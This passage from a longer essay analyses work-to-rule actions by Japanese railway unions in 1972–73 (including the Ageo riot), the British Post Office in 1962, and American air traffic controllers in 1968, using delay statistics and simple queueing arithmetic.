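| 15 May | Against the Okinawa agreement | 38 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 30 May–16 June | Against punishments; full payment of a wage award | 1,065 | 4.98 million | 23 |
| From 20 June | Full payment of the wage award | 420 | 1.97 million | 25 |
| 29 June–5 July | Against arrests | 17 | 1.13 million | 0 |
| 14–20 September | Against punishments; right to strike | 2,013 | 5.31 million | 15 |
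| 25–27 September | Against arrests | 229 | 700,000 | 1 |
| 21 October | International Anti-War Day | 61 | 230,000 | 0 |
| 14 December | Against changes to Chūō line platforms | 74 | 190,000 | 0 |
| 1–2 February 1973 | Against staff cuts linked to the Musashino line | 246 | 960,000 | 1 |
| 8–10 February | Right to strike | 1,322 | 3.40 million | 11 |
| 28 February–2 March | Against staff cuts linked to the Musashino line | 512 | 1.75 million | 7 |
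| 5–10 March | Safe running, first wave | 2,274 | 6.24 million (inferred) | 63 |
| 12–17 March (planned dates) | Safe running, second wave | 504 | 1.20 million | 10 |

Nagasawa's table omits the unit from the passenger figure for 5–10 March 1973, which it gives as 624. This cannot be a count of people, because JNR had cancelled more than two thousand commuter trains. The other entries are in units of ten thousand, and if this one is too, the figure is 6.24 million. That is about 2,700 passengers per cancelled train, within the range of about 2,400 to 3,900 for the other actions of 1973. The figure for 3–26 April 1972 comes to only about 430 per cancelled train and may also be a misprint.

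During the first wave of super-safe driving, JNR cancelled 2,274 trains in six days, or 379 a day, compared with 3,311 on the day of the strike. By this measure, a day of the work-to-rule was about 11 per cent as disruptive as a day of the strike. The figure was about 9 per cent for the week in September 1972 and less than 2 per cent for the long action of April 1972, when drivers used the ATS. These figures hardly support the popular claim that staff can halt an organization just by following its rules.

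Cancellation counts leave out delay, which was the main effect of driving slowly. Between 29 June and 5 July 1972, JNR cancelled only 17 trains, yet 1.13 million passengers were affected. Seventeen trains could not have carried that many people, so the total must include passengers on late trains. By passenger count, about 1.04 million people a day were affected in the week of 5–10 March, 18 per cent of the number on the strike day. Even this probably understates the harm, because it counts a ten-minute delay the same as a three-hour one.

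The strike day is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Nagasawa does not say how many trains JNR normally ran, so the 3,311 cancellations may not have been the whole service. The drivers also did not decide how many trains to cancel. When trains run late, managers often cancel some so that the rest can get back on time, and cancelling more might have shortened the delays.

### Overcrowding and the Ageo riot

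Drivers could do a great deal of harm with few cancellations because the railway had almost no spare capacity. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the number of people travelling into central Tokyo from its western suburbs and neighbouring prefectures rose by 830,000 between 1955 and 1965, and rush-hour demand far exceeded the trains' capacity.

On lines this busy, a slowdown delays the trains behind and also leaves people on the platform. Suppose ten trains an hour each have room for 1,000 passengers and carry 600. If one is cancelled, the other nine can take everybody, with about 667 on each. If all ten are already full, cancelling one leaves 1,000 people behind. Some of Tokyo's trains were well past full. One commuter wrote to the *Asahi* newspaper in March 1973 that even on normal days he stood for over an hour in a carriage with about three times its proper load, and that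 passengers should have been angry already.

Ageo, a commuter town about 40 kilometres north of central Tokyo, had a particularly poor train service for its size. New housing estates had brought in tens of thousands of people, and about 55,000 season-ticket holders used the station each day. The Takasaki line, which served the town, ran 69 expresses a day that skipped stations like Ageo and only 43 stopping trains. JNR lengthened some trains from 12 carriages to 15 in 1969. In 1970 and again in 1971, residents petitioned for a wider station and more capacity.

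By March 1973 some passengers at Ageo had lost hours to late trains. A 26-year-old office worker from the town told the *Asahi* that he had waited a total of six hours since the action began and often paid 1,000 yen for a taxi home. When he asked JNR for compensation, officials replied that Dōrō had caused the delays and JNR owed him nothing. Kokurō had scaled down its action by 12 March, but Dōrō began a second wave that day. That evening, passengers at Ageo surrounded an assistant stationmaster and demanded that Dōrō's chairman come out and face them.

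The riot began at about seven the next morning, when people could not get on the trains. Nagasawa puts the crowd at about 10,000, some of whom broke into the station offices, wrecked three trains and attacked staff. Time's *Commuters' Revolt* gives the same number and describes passengers pulling a driver from his cab and beating him. Tokyo Weekender reports that about 5,000 people were stranded. Passengers also invaded five other stations on the line. Trains stopped for 9 hours in one direction and 10.5 in the other, and the damage came to 7 million yen.

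Those hours without trains resulted from the dispute, but they don't show how much the railway depended on its drivers' judgment, because the rioters had closed the line. The riot may also have caused some of the 504 cancellations in the second wave.

### The riots of 24 April

Both unions cut back their action on the afternoon of the Ageo riot, but the spring wage round brought more. A strike over pensions on 17 April affected 3.8 million people in the Tokyo area. The *Asahi* reported less open anger at it than at the earlier slow running. A personnel manager at Fuji Bank had told the paper in March that he preferred a strike because it was easier to plan for. An office worker similarly said she accepted strikes but disliked half-measures that dragged on. During a work-to-rule, commuters still had to go to work and could not know when they would arrive. This may be why 63 people were hurt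 in the week of 5–10 March, compared with 18 on a strike day with many more cancellations.

On 24 April Dōrō resumed strong work-to-rule action, while Kokurō again held back. That night crowds damaged or occupied 38 stations, starting at Akabane in northern Tokyo and spreading to Ueno and Shinjuku. Police arrested 138 people for theft and other offences. Almost all of JNR's commuter trains in the Tokyo area stopped the next day, disrupting 6 million people's journeys. At Matsudo, about 150 stranded passengers made two assistant stationmasters lead them along the track to a subway connection eight kilometres away, and more than a thousand others followed.

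### Was the railway unsafe?

The unions blamed the disruption on a timetable that staff could keep only by taking risks. In March 1973 they presented nine demands, including two-person crews on the busiest lines, in long tunnels and at night, and bridges or underpasses in place of every unattended level crossing. JNR rejected the demands and warned Dōrō's chairman to stop the action.

They had some evidence for their complaint. The Funabashi collision had shown the danger of driving on without a working signal. After the Ageo riot, the government's chief cabinet secretary, Susumu Nikaidō, offered to pay for urgent work on crossings, signals and rolling stock from reserve funds, which suggests that ministers accepted at least part of the complaint. However, staff were also partly at fault, and Kokurō itself had warned its members against carelessness after a run of accidents in February.

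It is more doubtful that the unions acted out of concern for safety. Safe running was the stated aim of only two of the fifteen actions in Nagasawa's table. Nakano says that the Chiba drivers also made Funabashi a central issue in April 1972, but the unions used the same tactic over wages, dismissals, arrests and even the Vietnam War. They promised to give it up in return for the right to strike. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that normal driving was dangerous, because it would have been just as dangerous after Parliament changed the labour law.

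Drivers who obey an alarm to win a pay rise may still show that the timetable is unsafe, with trains running too close together for drivers to obey the alarm and keep to schedule. The ATS action is fair evidence of this, provided JNR did instruct drivers to override the device. Super-safe driving is much weaker evidence, because the drivers chose how slowly to go, and almost any timetable would fail if they went slowly enough.

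Many passengers had little patience with the argument. A 19-year-old office worker, whose handbag had been trampled at Shinjuku, told the *Yomiuri* newspaper that the unions seemed to be fighting the public instead of JNR. On the day of the Ageo riot, the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, told Parliament that the unions' action was illegal. Nikaidō blamed the April riots on public anger at illegal industrial action and said that using strikes to settle questions that belonged to Parliament was a challenge to democracy. Nagasawa thinks this deliberately ignored the passengers' anger at the government. Ageo's mayor had already complained that his town had accepted the government's housing estates but had asked in vain for the trains to serve them. Two days after the Ageo riot, JNR's president told a parliamentary committee that commuters on the Takasaki line would have no lasting solution until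 a new Shinkansen, or high-speed line, was built.

### The loss of public support

People who wrote to newspapers before the Ageo riot were irritated but mostly calm, and some expressed sympathy for strikes. Later writers were harsher towards the unions, though many also blamed JNR and the government. Letters are a poor substitute for an opinion poll, since editors choose which to print and contented passengers seldom write, but union members noticed the change too. Sōichi Nakamura, who led Kokurō's youth section in the Takasaki district, remembered that bystanders used to cheer the union's marches. Two years after the riot they heckled, and he realized that the union had lost local sympathy. His branch began to support other local workers, and when a woodworking company went bankrupt, members guarded its machinery for about a week so that nobody could remove it before the staff were paid.

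The unions' national leaders changed less, although accounts differ. Nakano says the riots frightened Dōrō's leaders into abandoning the work-to-rule for good, leaving only his own district to continue it, while Nagasawa says Dōrō kept using it vigorously. Kokurō certainly did not give it up, since Nagasawa records in *『国鉄新聞』の中の「スト権スト」1975* ("The 1975 Strike for the Right to Strike in the *Kokutetsu Shimbun*") that the union's newspaper was still reporting work-to-rule protests in June 1975.

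The government also became less willing to compromise. On 25 April 1973, the morning after the second riots, newspapers reported that the Supreme Court had retreated from earlier rulings that protected public employees from criminal penalties for striking. Nagasawa believes that the judgments and the two riots together encouraged the governing party to take a harder line. In November 1975 the public-corporation unions began a planned ten-day strike to win the right to strike. They called it off after eight days without winning that right, citing public opinion and the strike's effect on daily life.

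Kokurō had once organized more than 70 per cent of JNR's staff. By February 1987, two months before the government broke up and privatized the railway, its share had fallen below 30 per cent, according to The Labour Year Book of Japan's *国鉄分割・民営化問題* (1987). Nagasawa argues that the unions could not resist privatization because they had lost public support. That probably played a part, but the more immediate reason many members left was that they hoped to keep their jobs by joining unions that had agreed to cooperate with management.

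## The British Post Office, January 1962

On 1 January 1962, the Union of Post Office Workers began a national work-to-rule in support of a pay claim. The Post Office, which then ran Britain's telephones and telegraphs as well as its mail, was a government department, so MPs could question the minister in charge, Postmaster-General Reginald Bevins. His answers include a figure for how much of the mail still arrived on time. Ministers gave no such figure for trains in the railway dispute ten years later.

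### The pay pause

The government had been holding down public-sector pay since July 1961 to fight inflation. The union submitted its claim that same month, arguing that postal pay was falling behind manufacturing pay. As Hansard (1962) records, Bevins replied that civil service pay depended on what outside employers paid for comparable work, not on factory wages in general. He would negotiate once an official unit had finished the comparison, or go to arbitration. He refused the union's request for an interim payment before the pay pause ended.

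The Spectator's *Work to Misrule* (1962) called the action unfortunate but said the government had brought it on itself. Private firms had gone on raising wages, and electricians in the public service had won an increase merely because they could "exert pressure where it could hurt most". Postal workers were less free to exert such pressure by striking. According to Socialist Standard's *The Post Office work to rule*, published during the dispute, the attorney general had declared in 1946 that any civil servant who went on strike would lose his job and his pension.

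Bevins was willing to tolerate considerable disruption. He told the Evening News that if postal workers won a pay rise this way, the movement would spread "like wildfire" through the public sector and British industry. When an MP complained about the cost of the dispute, he said that even ten times the sum was "a row of beans" compared with the damage of giving way. His refusal to settle in January is therefore poor evidence that the action was weak.

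### What staff did

Post Office regulations ran to several thousand pages. Time reported that when staff began to follow them, van drivers taking mail to railway terminals waited for a space at the kerb instead of double- or triple-parking as usual, and missed the trains. Postmen would carry no more than the regulation load of 35 pounds (16 kg).

Both practices look like tolerated shortcuts that staff had stopped taking. The 35-pound limit was clear, and a postman who normally carried 45 pounds was breaking it, presumably with his supervisor's knowledge. The Post Office could have made the shortcuts unnecessary by arranging reserved parking bays for its drivers and hiring more postmen. It saved the cost of doing so as long as staff bent the rules.

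Short waits could cause long delays because the trains ran to a timetable. For example, if a van carrying 20,000 letters waited 15 minutes for a parking space, it could miss the evening train. If the next train arrived too late for the morning delivery, all the letters would be a day late.

The Press' *Mails Delayed* (1962) reported that on the second day of the action many parts of Britain had no letter or parcel deliveries and telegrams ran up to eight hours late. The Post Office at first blamed snow and frost, which may have been partly true, but Socialist Standard noted that service did not improve when the weather did. By 4 January, the Post Office was refusing reduced-rate advertisements and circulars.

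Two days later, the controller of the Mount Pleasant sorting office in London said the office held 3 million items instead of the usual 600,000 and was falling behind by another 750,000 a day. His figures come from the *Evening Standard*, as quoted in the IWW's *A Worker's Guide to Direct Action*. On 10 January, Bevins had to suspend the parcel post to and from London.

At the controller's rate, Mount Pleasant alone would have held 6 million items by then, but it probably held far fewer. A Pathé newsreel from the second week, listed in the Great Britain Philatelic Society's *Videos*, reported 2.5 million letters held up in London. The two figures may not measure the same things, but they suggest that managers stopped the backlog growing within days, partly by turning mail away.

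### The national figures and one newspaper's post

On 23 January, Bevins told the Commons that the Post Office had spent about £¼ million extra on overtime, temporary staff and diverting mail. He put lost postal revenue at about £¾ million, though extra telephone calls offset part of it. Some businesses had suffered, but he saw no significant effect on the national economy.

Lost revenue is a bad measure of how slowly staff worked. People pay for a stamp before they post a letter, so a letter that arrives four days late earns the Post Office as much as one that arrives on time. The £¾ million in lost revenue must have come mainly from mail that the Post Office refused or that people decided not to send. Managers had suspended the parcel post to cope with the action, so part of the loss came from their own response.

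The punctuality of letters is more informative. On 30 January, according to Hansard, Bevins said sampling indicated that 75 per cent of letters were arriving the day after collection. The nearest normal years with published rates are 1964, at 91 per cent of fully paid letters, and 1967, at 93 per cent (Hansard, 1968). If the normal rate in 1962 was also about 91 per cent, the share of late letters had risen from about 9 per cent to 25 per cent, and the Post Office was still delivering on time about four-fifths of the letters it normally would.

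That figure probably understates the action's effect. Bevins said the situation was by then "a good deal better than it was", so the rate must have been lower earlier in the month. Staff also had less to handle, because London's parcel post was still suspended, London offices were refusing large postings of circulars, and the Post Office had asked the public and businesses to post less.

On the same day, the MP Henry Kerby asked about post to the *New Daily*, a London newspaper. On 20 January, only 3 of its 123 letters had arrived on time, and most were four or more days late. At the normal rate, about 112 would have been on time. Bevins replied that the letters came through the West Central District Office, where staff had responded to the union's call but were also short-handed. Kerby presumably chose the example because it was so bad.

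A queue of unsorted letters can reduce punctuality to 2 per cent even if output falls much less. By 20 January, the action had lasted 18 working days, counting Saturdays. An office that sorted letters strictly in order of arrival and got through 14 days' worth of post in that time would be delivering every letter four days late, although its output would have fallen by only 22 per cent.

The national rate could stay fairly high because such offices handled only part of the country's mail. If 18 per cent of letters had passed through offices where 2 per cent arrived on time, and the usual 91 per cent of the rest had arrived on time, the national rate would have been 75 per cent. This calculation is only illustrative, because the newspaper's figure is ten days older than the national one, but it fits Bevins's statement that the delays were worst in London. A letter between two provincial towns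 whose staff had ignored the union would have arrived as usual.

### How many took part

When Bevins suspended the parcel post, he said that only a fifth of postmen were working to rule. The union denied it. Neither side was a neutral source, because a higher number made the union look stronger.

If Bevins's number was right, the recorded delays may show only a small part of the disruption the staff could have caused. In a hypothetical office of 100 sorters who each sort 1,000 letters an hour, 20 working at half speed would cut output by 10,000 letters an hour, or 10 per cent. If managers recovered 8,000 of those with overtime and temporary staff, output would be only 2 per cent below normal. If all 100 took part, output would fall by 50 per cent, and managers would have no willing sorters to offer overtime to.

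The disputed number of participants also affects how much each one must have slowed to cause a given loss. If a fifth of staff cause a 10 per cent fall before any countermeasures, each has slowed by half, compared with only an eighth if four-fifths of staff cause the same fall. Bevins used his low figure to show that the union had little support, but if he was right, the Post Office depended more on each postman's cooperation than the union's account implies.

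The fifth of postmen who took part nationally may also have been spread very unevenly. If a quarter of all postmen worked in London, for example, 60 per cent of them could have taken part and only about 7 per cent elsewhere. That would help to explain why the *New Daily* waited days for letters while most of the country got its post the next morning.

This dispute is a better test of written rules than the railway action of 1972 because lost overtime explains less of the delay. The railway unions had told their members to refuse overtime, whereas enough postal staff were working it in 1962 for managers to rely on it. A sorter who worked slowly by day could even earn extra by clearing the backlog in the evening, which may have made the action easier to sustain.

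Diverting mail was less reliable. By 8 January, the Post Office was sending London's unsorted mail as far as Edinburgh, Portsmouth, Peterborough and Cardiff, but these offices had limited spare capacity. A union spokesman told the Evening Standard that Mount Pleasant had sent 350 bags of Essex mail to Peterborough, which returned them because it was full, and that officials at Mount Pleasant then ordered the bags straight back to Peterborough. If the story is true, diverting those letters delayed them more than leaving them at Mount Pleasant would have.

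### Suspending the rules

Several MPs wondered why the Post Office did not change the rules that caused delay. When John Howard asked Bevins to change them, Bevins answered that the rules, "if interpreted with goodwill and common sense, should not cause delay". He gave Harry Hynd the same reply in the chamber. Hansard records both answers, in which he also promised to review the rules soon.

His defence works for rules that leave room for interpretation, and the Court of Appeal took a similar view of the railway rule book in 1972. It does not work for the load limit, because postmen who carried 45 pounds instead of 35 had been ignoring the rule, however good their intentions. Bevins was also conceding that the mail depended on staff using common sense, which is much of what writers such as Scott claim about organizations in general.

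An Australian postal official had made a bolder claim in 1950, when postmen in Sydney held a two-day "regulation strike", saying that careful compliance with the rules would "do nothing but improve" deliveries. *Regulation Strike*, a report in New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Papers Past, lists some of the rules the postmen followed. They had to lock their bicycles whenever they left them, keep off footpaths, open and close the letter bag at every delivery, and hand letters only to the addressee or an agent with proof of authority. The official's claim is hard to believe, because if a postman makes 300 stops and these rules add 20 seconds to each, he finishes 100 minutes late.

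Bevins did suspend some rules in a parallel dispute with the Post Office Engineering Union, whose members were also working to rule. In February, he said he had suspended or partly suspended "a very limited number of rules" in six telephone areas. According to Hansard, the changes affected just over 100 men out of 70,000.

In principle, suspending a rule is a good way to find out why a work-to-rule causes delay. If staff have only given up a safe shortcut, the work should return to its usual speed, and if it stays slow, the delay has another cause. Bevins did not say whether the 100 men worked any faster afterwards, so the result is unknown.

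The scale may have been small because few rules both slowed the work and were safe to drop. A rule that required a second man for work at the top of a telegraph pole, for instance, would slow repairs, but a manager could hardly suspend it to win a dispute. Bevins may also have been reluctant to suspend many rules because doing so would have suggested that the union was right about them.

Managers may also have struggled to find the rules that mattered. On 19 February, while the engineers were still working to rule, an MP asked Bevins to put their rules in the Commons library. According to Hansard, he declined because the complete instructions were "extremely voluminous", but offered to answer questions about particular rules. Engineers are unlikely to have kept all of them in mind on an ordinary day.

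Another limit of suspending a rule is that somebody then has to decide what to do instead, and giving staff permission to use their judgment does not make them use it. An engineer who wants to cause delay can telephone his supervisor for instructions, as Verizon's technicians did in 2003.

### The Austrian clerks and the French bridges

Two of the most repeated stories about working to rule have much weaker sources than the British postal dispute. In one, Austrian postal clerks who had been letting obviously light letters through began to weigh every item to check its postage. By the second day, unweighed mail had clogged the office. In the other, French train crews inspected every bridge. The IWW tells both stories on its website without a date, a town or a source.

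The edition of its direct-action guide that the IWW (2025) now distributes lists only one reference on the Austrian post, a 2005 news report about threatened protests against privatization. The weighing story is still plausible. If a clerk takes five seconds to weigh a letter and put it back, 10,000 letters take almost 14 hours. If true, the story would be a good example of employees using judgment to serve a rule's purpose without following its wording.

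Austrian postal workers worked to rule in 1923. *Chaotic Austria*, a Southland Times article from that June available on Papers Past, describes a campaign of "passive resistance" by postal, telegraph and telephone staff who wanted to keep their cheap railway tickets. They began following every old regulation exactly. One required a second official to accompany any postman carrying registered letters worth more than 20,000 crowns in total. Inflation had reduced that sum to less than eighteen pence, so no postman could deliver registered letters alone. Telephone operators went back to looking up each number and checking that someone answered before they connected a call.

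The correspondent had no sympathy for the staff and wrote on the first day, so the report is better evidence of what the staff did than of how well it worked. The report also makes the 20,000-crown rule look like neglect. The government could have raised that rule's threshold without relying on anyone's judgment.

The report does not mention anyone weighing letters. The story may come from another dispute, since Austrians had been using passive resistance for years. Papers Past's *Passive Resistance Strike* (1907) reports that 70,000 Austrian railway employees had begun passive resistance over wages. That makes the story of the clerks more believable but does not confirm it.

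The French story changed as people retold it. The American organizer Elizabeth Gurley Flynn did not mention bridges when she told it in 1916, in the early IWW pamphlet on the railway "book of rules". In her version, the authorities had blamed a stationmaster for an accident, and his union told staff to obey the book to the letter. Ticket clerks refused to give change, and crews examined every bolt on the engine while the train stood for an hour and a half. Flynn wrote that within three days the French railways were so demoralized that the authorities had to clear the stationmaster.

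The bridges appear in *A Worker's Guide to Direct Action*, which the IWW revised from a 1974 newspaper supplement. There the trains "ran late", while in the website's version none ran on time. Flynn and the later writers may have had different disputes in mind, but none of them named a year, a line or a newspaper that a reader could check. The stories illustrate how a work-to-rule might happen but are not evidence that one did.

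The 1970s guide also included the British postal dispute, with dates, names and quotations from the Evening Standard. The website's page on working to rule leaves out the dispute and describes the Austrian clerks instead.

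## American air traffic controllers, summer 1968

On 3 July 1968, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) announced that its members would keep aircraft as far apart as their manual required. On 19 July, delays around New York reached three hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, judged that they had worsened delays caused mainly by an overloaded system. The dispute is a good test of how much the effect of a work-to-rule depends on spare capacity. Spacing aircraft more closely than the manual allowed had kept traffic moving, but it could also have killed people, so its usefulness does not settle whether controllers should have done it.

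### Separation standards

Separation standards are the minimum distances, heights or times that controllers must keep between aircraft. According to AVweb's *ATC History*, U.S. airlines opened the first control station at Newark in 1935, after agreeing to share flight plans and coordinate departure times, routes and altitudes. Radar later let controllers see the gap between two aircraft and measure it in miles.

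Controllers' main duty is to separate aircraft flying under instrument rules. Pilots flying under visual rules watch for other aircraft themselves. In *The only way to fly*, a public broadcasting series, a spokesperson for New York's control centre explained that nearly all aircraft fly under instrument rules in bad weather, so controllers have more aircraft to keep apart.

A separation standard is a minimum, so a controller who means to obey it has to aim for a little more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the minimum is 3 miles and actual gaps vary around the intended one with a standard deviation of half a mile. If the controller aims for exactly 3 miles, about half the gaps will be too short. Aiming for 4 miles will keep about 98 per cent of them within the rule. Strict compliance can therefore add a mile to the gap between aircraft even if the controller doesn't want to cause delay.

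Judging the gap between aircraft takes skill, but engineers could automate part of it. In a July staff bulletin, the FAA (1968) described a computer that calculated approach speeds and separation distances more accurately than controllers could, allowing a busy airport to land more aircraft in the same time.

The best evidence of how closely controllers spaced aircraft before the dispute is contested. In 1967, *Time*'s *Aviation* section reported claims by a union spokesman named Lyman. He said controllers between Boston and Washington reported five to nine incidents a week in which aircraft came closer than the FAA minimum, but the true number was 20 to 25. He said many went unreported because controllers did not want to leave their work or get themselves or a flight crew into trouble. The FAA called the union's charges exaggerated.

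Even 25 incidents a week is few compared with the traffic. New York's three main airports handled 3,588 take-offs and landings on 3 July 1968, according to Graham's Financial Times article that August, *Crowded Skies Air System “Has Collapsed” in U.S. “Golden Triangle”*. That rate would amount to about 25,000 a week. If Lyman counted every breach, controllers broke the minimum about once in a thousand flights, and keeping to it would have delayed hardly anyone. Either breaches were much more common than he thought, or the controllers who caused delays in July 1968 were widening gaps that were already legal. Lyman may also have counted only the breaches that alarmed someone.

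### Operation Air Safety

Dissatisfied controllers in the New York area founded PATCO in January 1968, and by the end of June it had well over 5,000 members. As federal employees, they could not legally strike. On 3 July PATCO's president, Michael Rock, announced "Operation Air Safety", a campaign to maintain the prescribed separation between aircraft. According to the FAA's chronology, quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2008), he charged that supervisors were violating the standards to accommodate heavy traffic. He said PATCO's controllers would from then on "go by the procedures in the manual".

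If Rock was right, the controllers were giving up a tolerated shortcut that their supervisors also took. The rule was also clearer than the one that required British drivers to satisfy themselves about their engines, because anyone with a radar screen could check whether two aircraft were too close. But it set only a minimum distance, so a controller who left 6 miles where 3 would do was still obeying it, and a supervisor could not easily tell whether the controller was being cautious or obstructive.

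Graham found that during the dispute controllers were working six-day weeks in towers and centres that still fell short of the FAA's minimum staffing. Lost overtime therefore does not explain the American delays, though it probably caused much of the disruption on British Rail in 1972.

### The delays of 19 July

On 19 July, 1,927 aircraft around New York took off or landed late, some by as much as three hours, according to the FAA's entry for that day, reprinted in former controller Don Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). If traffic was about as heavy as on 3 July, that was more than half of the flights. The jam spread to other major airports. The FAA wrote that PATCO's slowdown had "exacerbated" the congestion, but that the underlying cause was "an inadequate and long-neglected air traffic control and airport system" that could not handle the summer tourist traffic.

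The FAA had something to gain from this explanation. In the week of the jam, a Senate committee recommended 1,505 additional air traffic posts and nearly three times as much money for facilities and equipment as the government had requested. But the FAA was also criticizing itself by admitting to long neglect, and there is independent evidence that the system was overloaded.

Long delays had occurred well before 1968. On one day in August 1958, which the Franklin Institute studied, a government research aircraft waited three hours to fly from New Jersey to Washington while controllers held many others. By 1968, airlines had scheduled 14 departures from Kennedy airport for the same moment on an ordinary day, which Graham said made a half-hour delay automatic. He also reported that the FAA had not increased its number of controllers for about five years before the spring of 1967. Fully training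 a controller took a year and a half, so the staff the FAA was hiring in 1968 could not help much that summer.

Delays also spread because each control centre protected itself. In Graham's example, New York tells Cleveland to send no more than 20 aircraft in the next hour. Cleveland had planned to send 30, so ten wait there and take up space. Cleveland then limits arrivals from Denver, which has to hold aircraft too. Graham reported that a delay at Kennedy had actually kept a flight on the ground in Los Angeles.

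Kraus and Hubbard report in *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management* that delays at airports nationwide rose by 30 per cent that summer. They attribute the increase to both growing demand and the slowdown, and say that limited runways, overscheduling and the centres' conflicting restrictions made it worse. In 1970, the FAA tried coordinating the restrictions from Washington. Its air traffic chief, William Flener, told the New York Times that "we could move a lot more traffic than we thought we could". The FAA's managers in 1968 probably added to the traffic lost to the slowdown, whereas managers at the British Post Office had won back some of the mail lost to the work-to-rule there.

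The date of the jam also makes its cause harder to determine. On 15 July, the FAA had begun moving New York's radar control into a new common room at Kennedy. The FAA expected the room to speed up traffic, but controllers may have worked more slowly for a few days while they got used to it, regardless of their views on the dispute.

The number of controllers who deliberately caused delay is uncertain. Graham wrote that the FAA had looked hard and found only one or two, whom it moved to other jobs. He thought nobody who had watched controllers at work could believe they were going slow. But looking busy is poor evidence against a slowdown, because a controller who leaves an extra mile between arrivals soon has aircraft circling overhead and has to talk to more pilots.

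### The effect of one extra mile

A change in the spacing between aircraft that is too small to notice could cause long delays. Suppose aircraft approach a runway one behind another at 140 knots (nautical miles an hour). If they are 3 nautical miles apart, the runway can take about 47 arrivals an hour (140 ÷ 3), but if they are 4 nautical miles apart, it can take only 35.

Suppose 42 aircraft arrive each hour. At 3-mile spacing the runway can handle all of them, and any queue that forms by chance soon disappears. At 4-mile spacing it can handle only 35, so the queue grows by 7 aircraft an hour. After three hours 21 are waiting, and the next to arrive waits 21 ÷ 35 of an hour, or 36 minutes.

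The same extra mile has very different effects at other levels of traffic. At 3-mile spacing, none of the cases below would produce a lasting queue.

| Arrivals per hour | Aircraft waiting after three hours at 4-mile spacing | Wait for the next arrival |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0 | None |
| 38 | 9 | 15 minutes |
| 42 | 21 | 36 minutes |
| 46 | 33 | 57 minutes |

If controllers added a mile to every gap between aircraft, passengers at the busiest of these airports would be nearly an hour late, while those at the quietest would not notice. When a system has no slack, a small change in behaviour can cause a large delay, as it also did on Tokyo's overcrowded commuter lines.

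The queue also outlasts the rush that caused it. If arrivals fall from 42 an hour to 30 after three hours, the queue shrinks by only 5 aircraft an hour and takes more than four hours to clear. By then about 250 aircraft have landed at least slightly late. A count of late aircraft, such as the FAA's 1,927, can therefore be very high even if controllers have changed their work only slightly.

However, one extra mile could not easily have caused the three-hour delays. At 35 landings an hour, a three-hour wait means a queue of 105 aircraft, which would take 15 hours to form if it grew by 7 aircraft an hour. Bad weather can produce a long queue much faster. *Time* later reported in its Aviation section that Kennedy had been handling as many as 128 take-offs and landings an hour between 5 and 8 in the evening. The FAA was proposing to limit the airport to 80 an hour when pilots had to fly on instruments.

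Suppose, as an extreme case, that 128 flights an hour had tried to use Kennedy for three hours in such weather. Even with no controller working to rule, 144 flights would have been waiting by 8 o'clock, and the next would have waited an hour and 48 minutes. If controllers had been cautious enough to reduce the rate from 80 flights an hour to 70, the slowdown would have added about 40 minutes, bringing the wait to nearly two and a half hours.

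The FAA's entry for 19 July does not mention the weather, but Aviation Week's *Business & Commercial Aviation News From September 1968* described delays of two to four hours at New York as usual in bad weather. Oscar Bakke, an FAA planner who had predicted the previous summer that the system would break down in 1968, told Graham that once a system was saturated, one small extra straw could break it even if everything was working fairly smoothly.

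### Fewer flights instead of closer spacing

If lack of capacity was the main problem, the FAA could reduce delays by accepting fewer flights. A congressional hearing on 1 August 1968 considered limiting traffic at major airports and improving airline scheduling, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Emergency Problems Confronting the Air Traffic Control System* (1968). From June 1969, the FAA set hourly quotas for instrument flights at the three New York airports, Washington National and O'Hare in Chicago. Until then, aircraft had landed and taken off first come, first served, so nothing had stopped airlines from scheduling more flights than the runways could take.

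The FAA later reported that the share of late flights at the five airports had fallen substantially. The quotas probably caused much of the drop, though an economic downturn also reduced flying and the agency had begun to coordinate traffic nationally.

PATCO kept using slowdowns. The FAA called one in the spring of 1978 a "work to rule", and it ended when the union agreed to obey a court injunction, according to entries from the agency's chronology reproduced on the website aiREFORM. A one-day slowdown at O'Hare in August 1980 cost airlines almost $1 million in extra fuel, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz.

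On 3 August 1981, the union called a full strike over pay, hours and pensions. President Ronald Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return and dismissed more than 11,000 who did not. On the first day, many flights were cancelled and others waited up to two hours on the runway. But Magnuson reported in *Turbulence in the Tower* that airlines were operating 65 per cent of their scheduled flights on Monday and 83 per cent by Thursday. At the end of the week, the FAA ordered the 22 largest airports to halve scheduled flights for at least a month.

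In 1981, the controllers who remained spaced aircraft much more widely than before. At O'Hare, each arriving aircraft had to stay 20 miles behind the one in front instead of the usual 5. At 140 knots, that reduces the capacity of one line of arrivals from 28 an hour to 7. The FAA kept most of the excess flights from taking off. In the summer of 1968, when nobody was limiting traffic, the same change would have left many aircraft waiting in the air over Chicago.

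The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, examined the system that August and September. Its investigators surveyed 45 facilities and interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors for the report *Air Traffic Control System*. They found that about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers had walked out, and that the system could still handle 75 to 83 per cent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. The board concluded that the FAA had not changed or compromised any basic procedure to keep traffic moving, and that the system could remain highly safe while the agency rebuilt it.

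The investigators presumably spoke mainly to people who had stayed at work and had reason to defend how they were coping. Tired staff may not always have followed the basic procedures, even though the investigators found those procedures intact. Some staff worked 12-hour shifts at first, and those at the Atlanta control centre worked ten hours a day, six days a week, for a year. The capacity figure covers only airlines, and the FAA gave private and corporate aircraft lower priority.

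The comparison with the 1981 strike suggests that the number of flights mattered more in 1968 than any special willingness to cut corners. In 1981, a system that had lost two-thirds of its controllers could run within its procedures once the FAA controlled demand. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA had prepared for the 1981 strike, could call on supervisors and military controllers, and had installed better radar equipment during the 1970s. It also had to ration flights, and the last special restrictions ended only in the spring of 1984, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012).

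### Good judgment or hidden risk

If controllers were routinely letting aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation before July 1968, they may have been using good judgment. The standard has to cover slow and fast aircraft, experienced and inexperienced pilots, and clear and cloudy skies. A controller who sees two similar jets in line at the same speed on a clear afternoon may know that a slightly smaller gap is safe. On this view, the rule was too cautious for many situations, and controllers corrected for that where they could.

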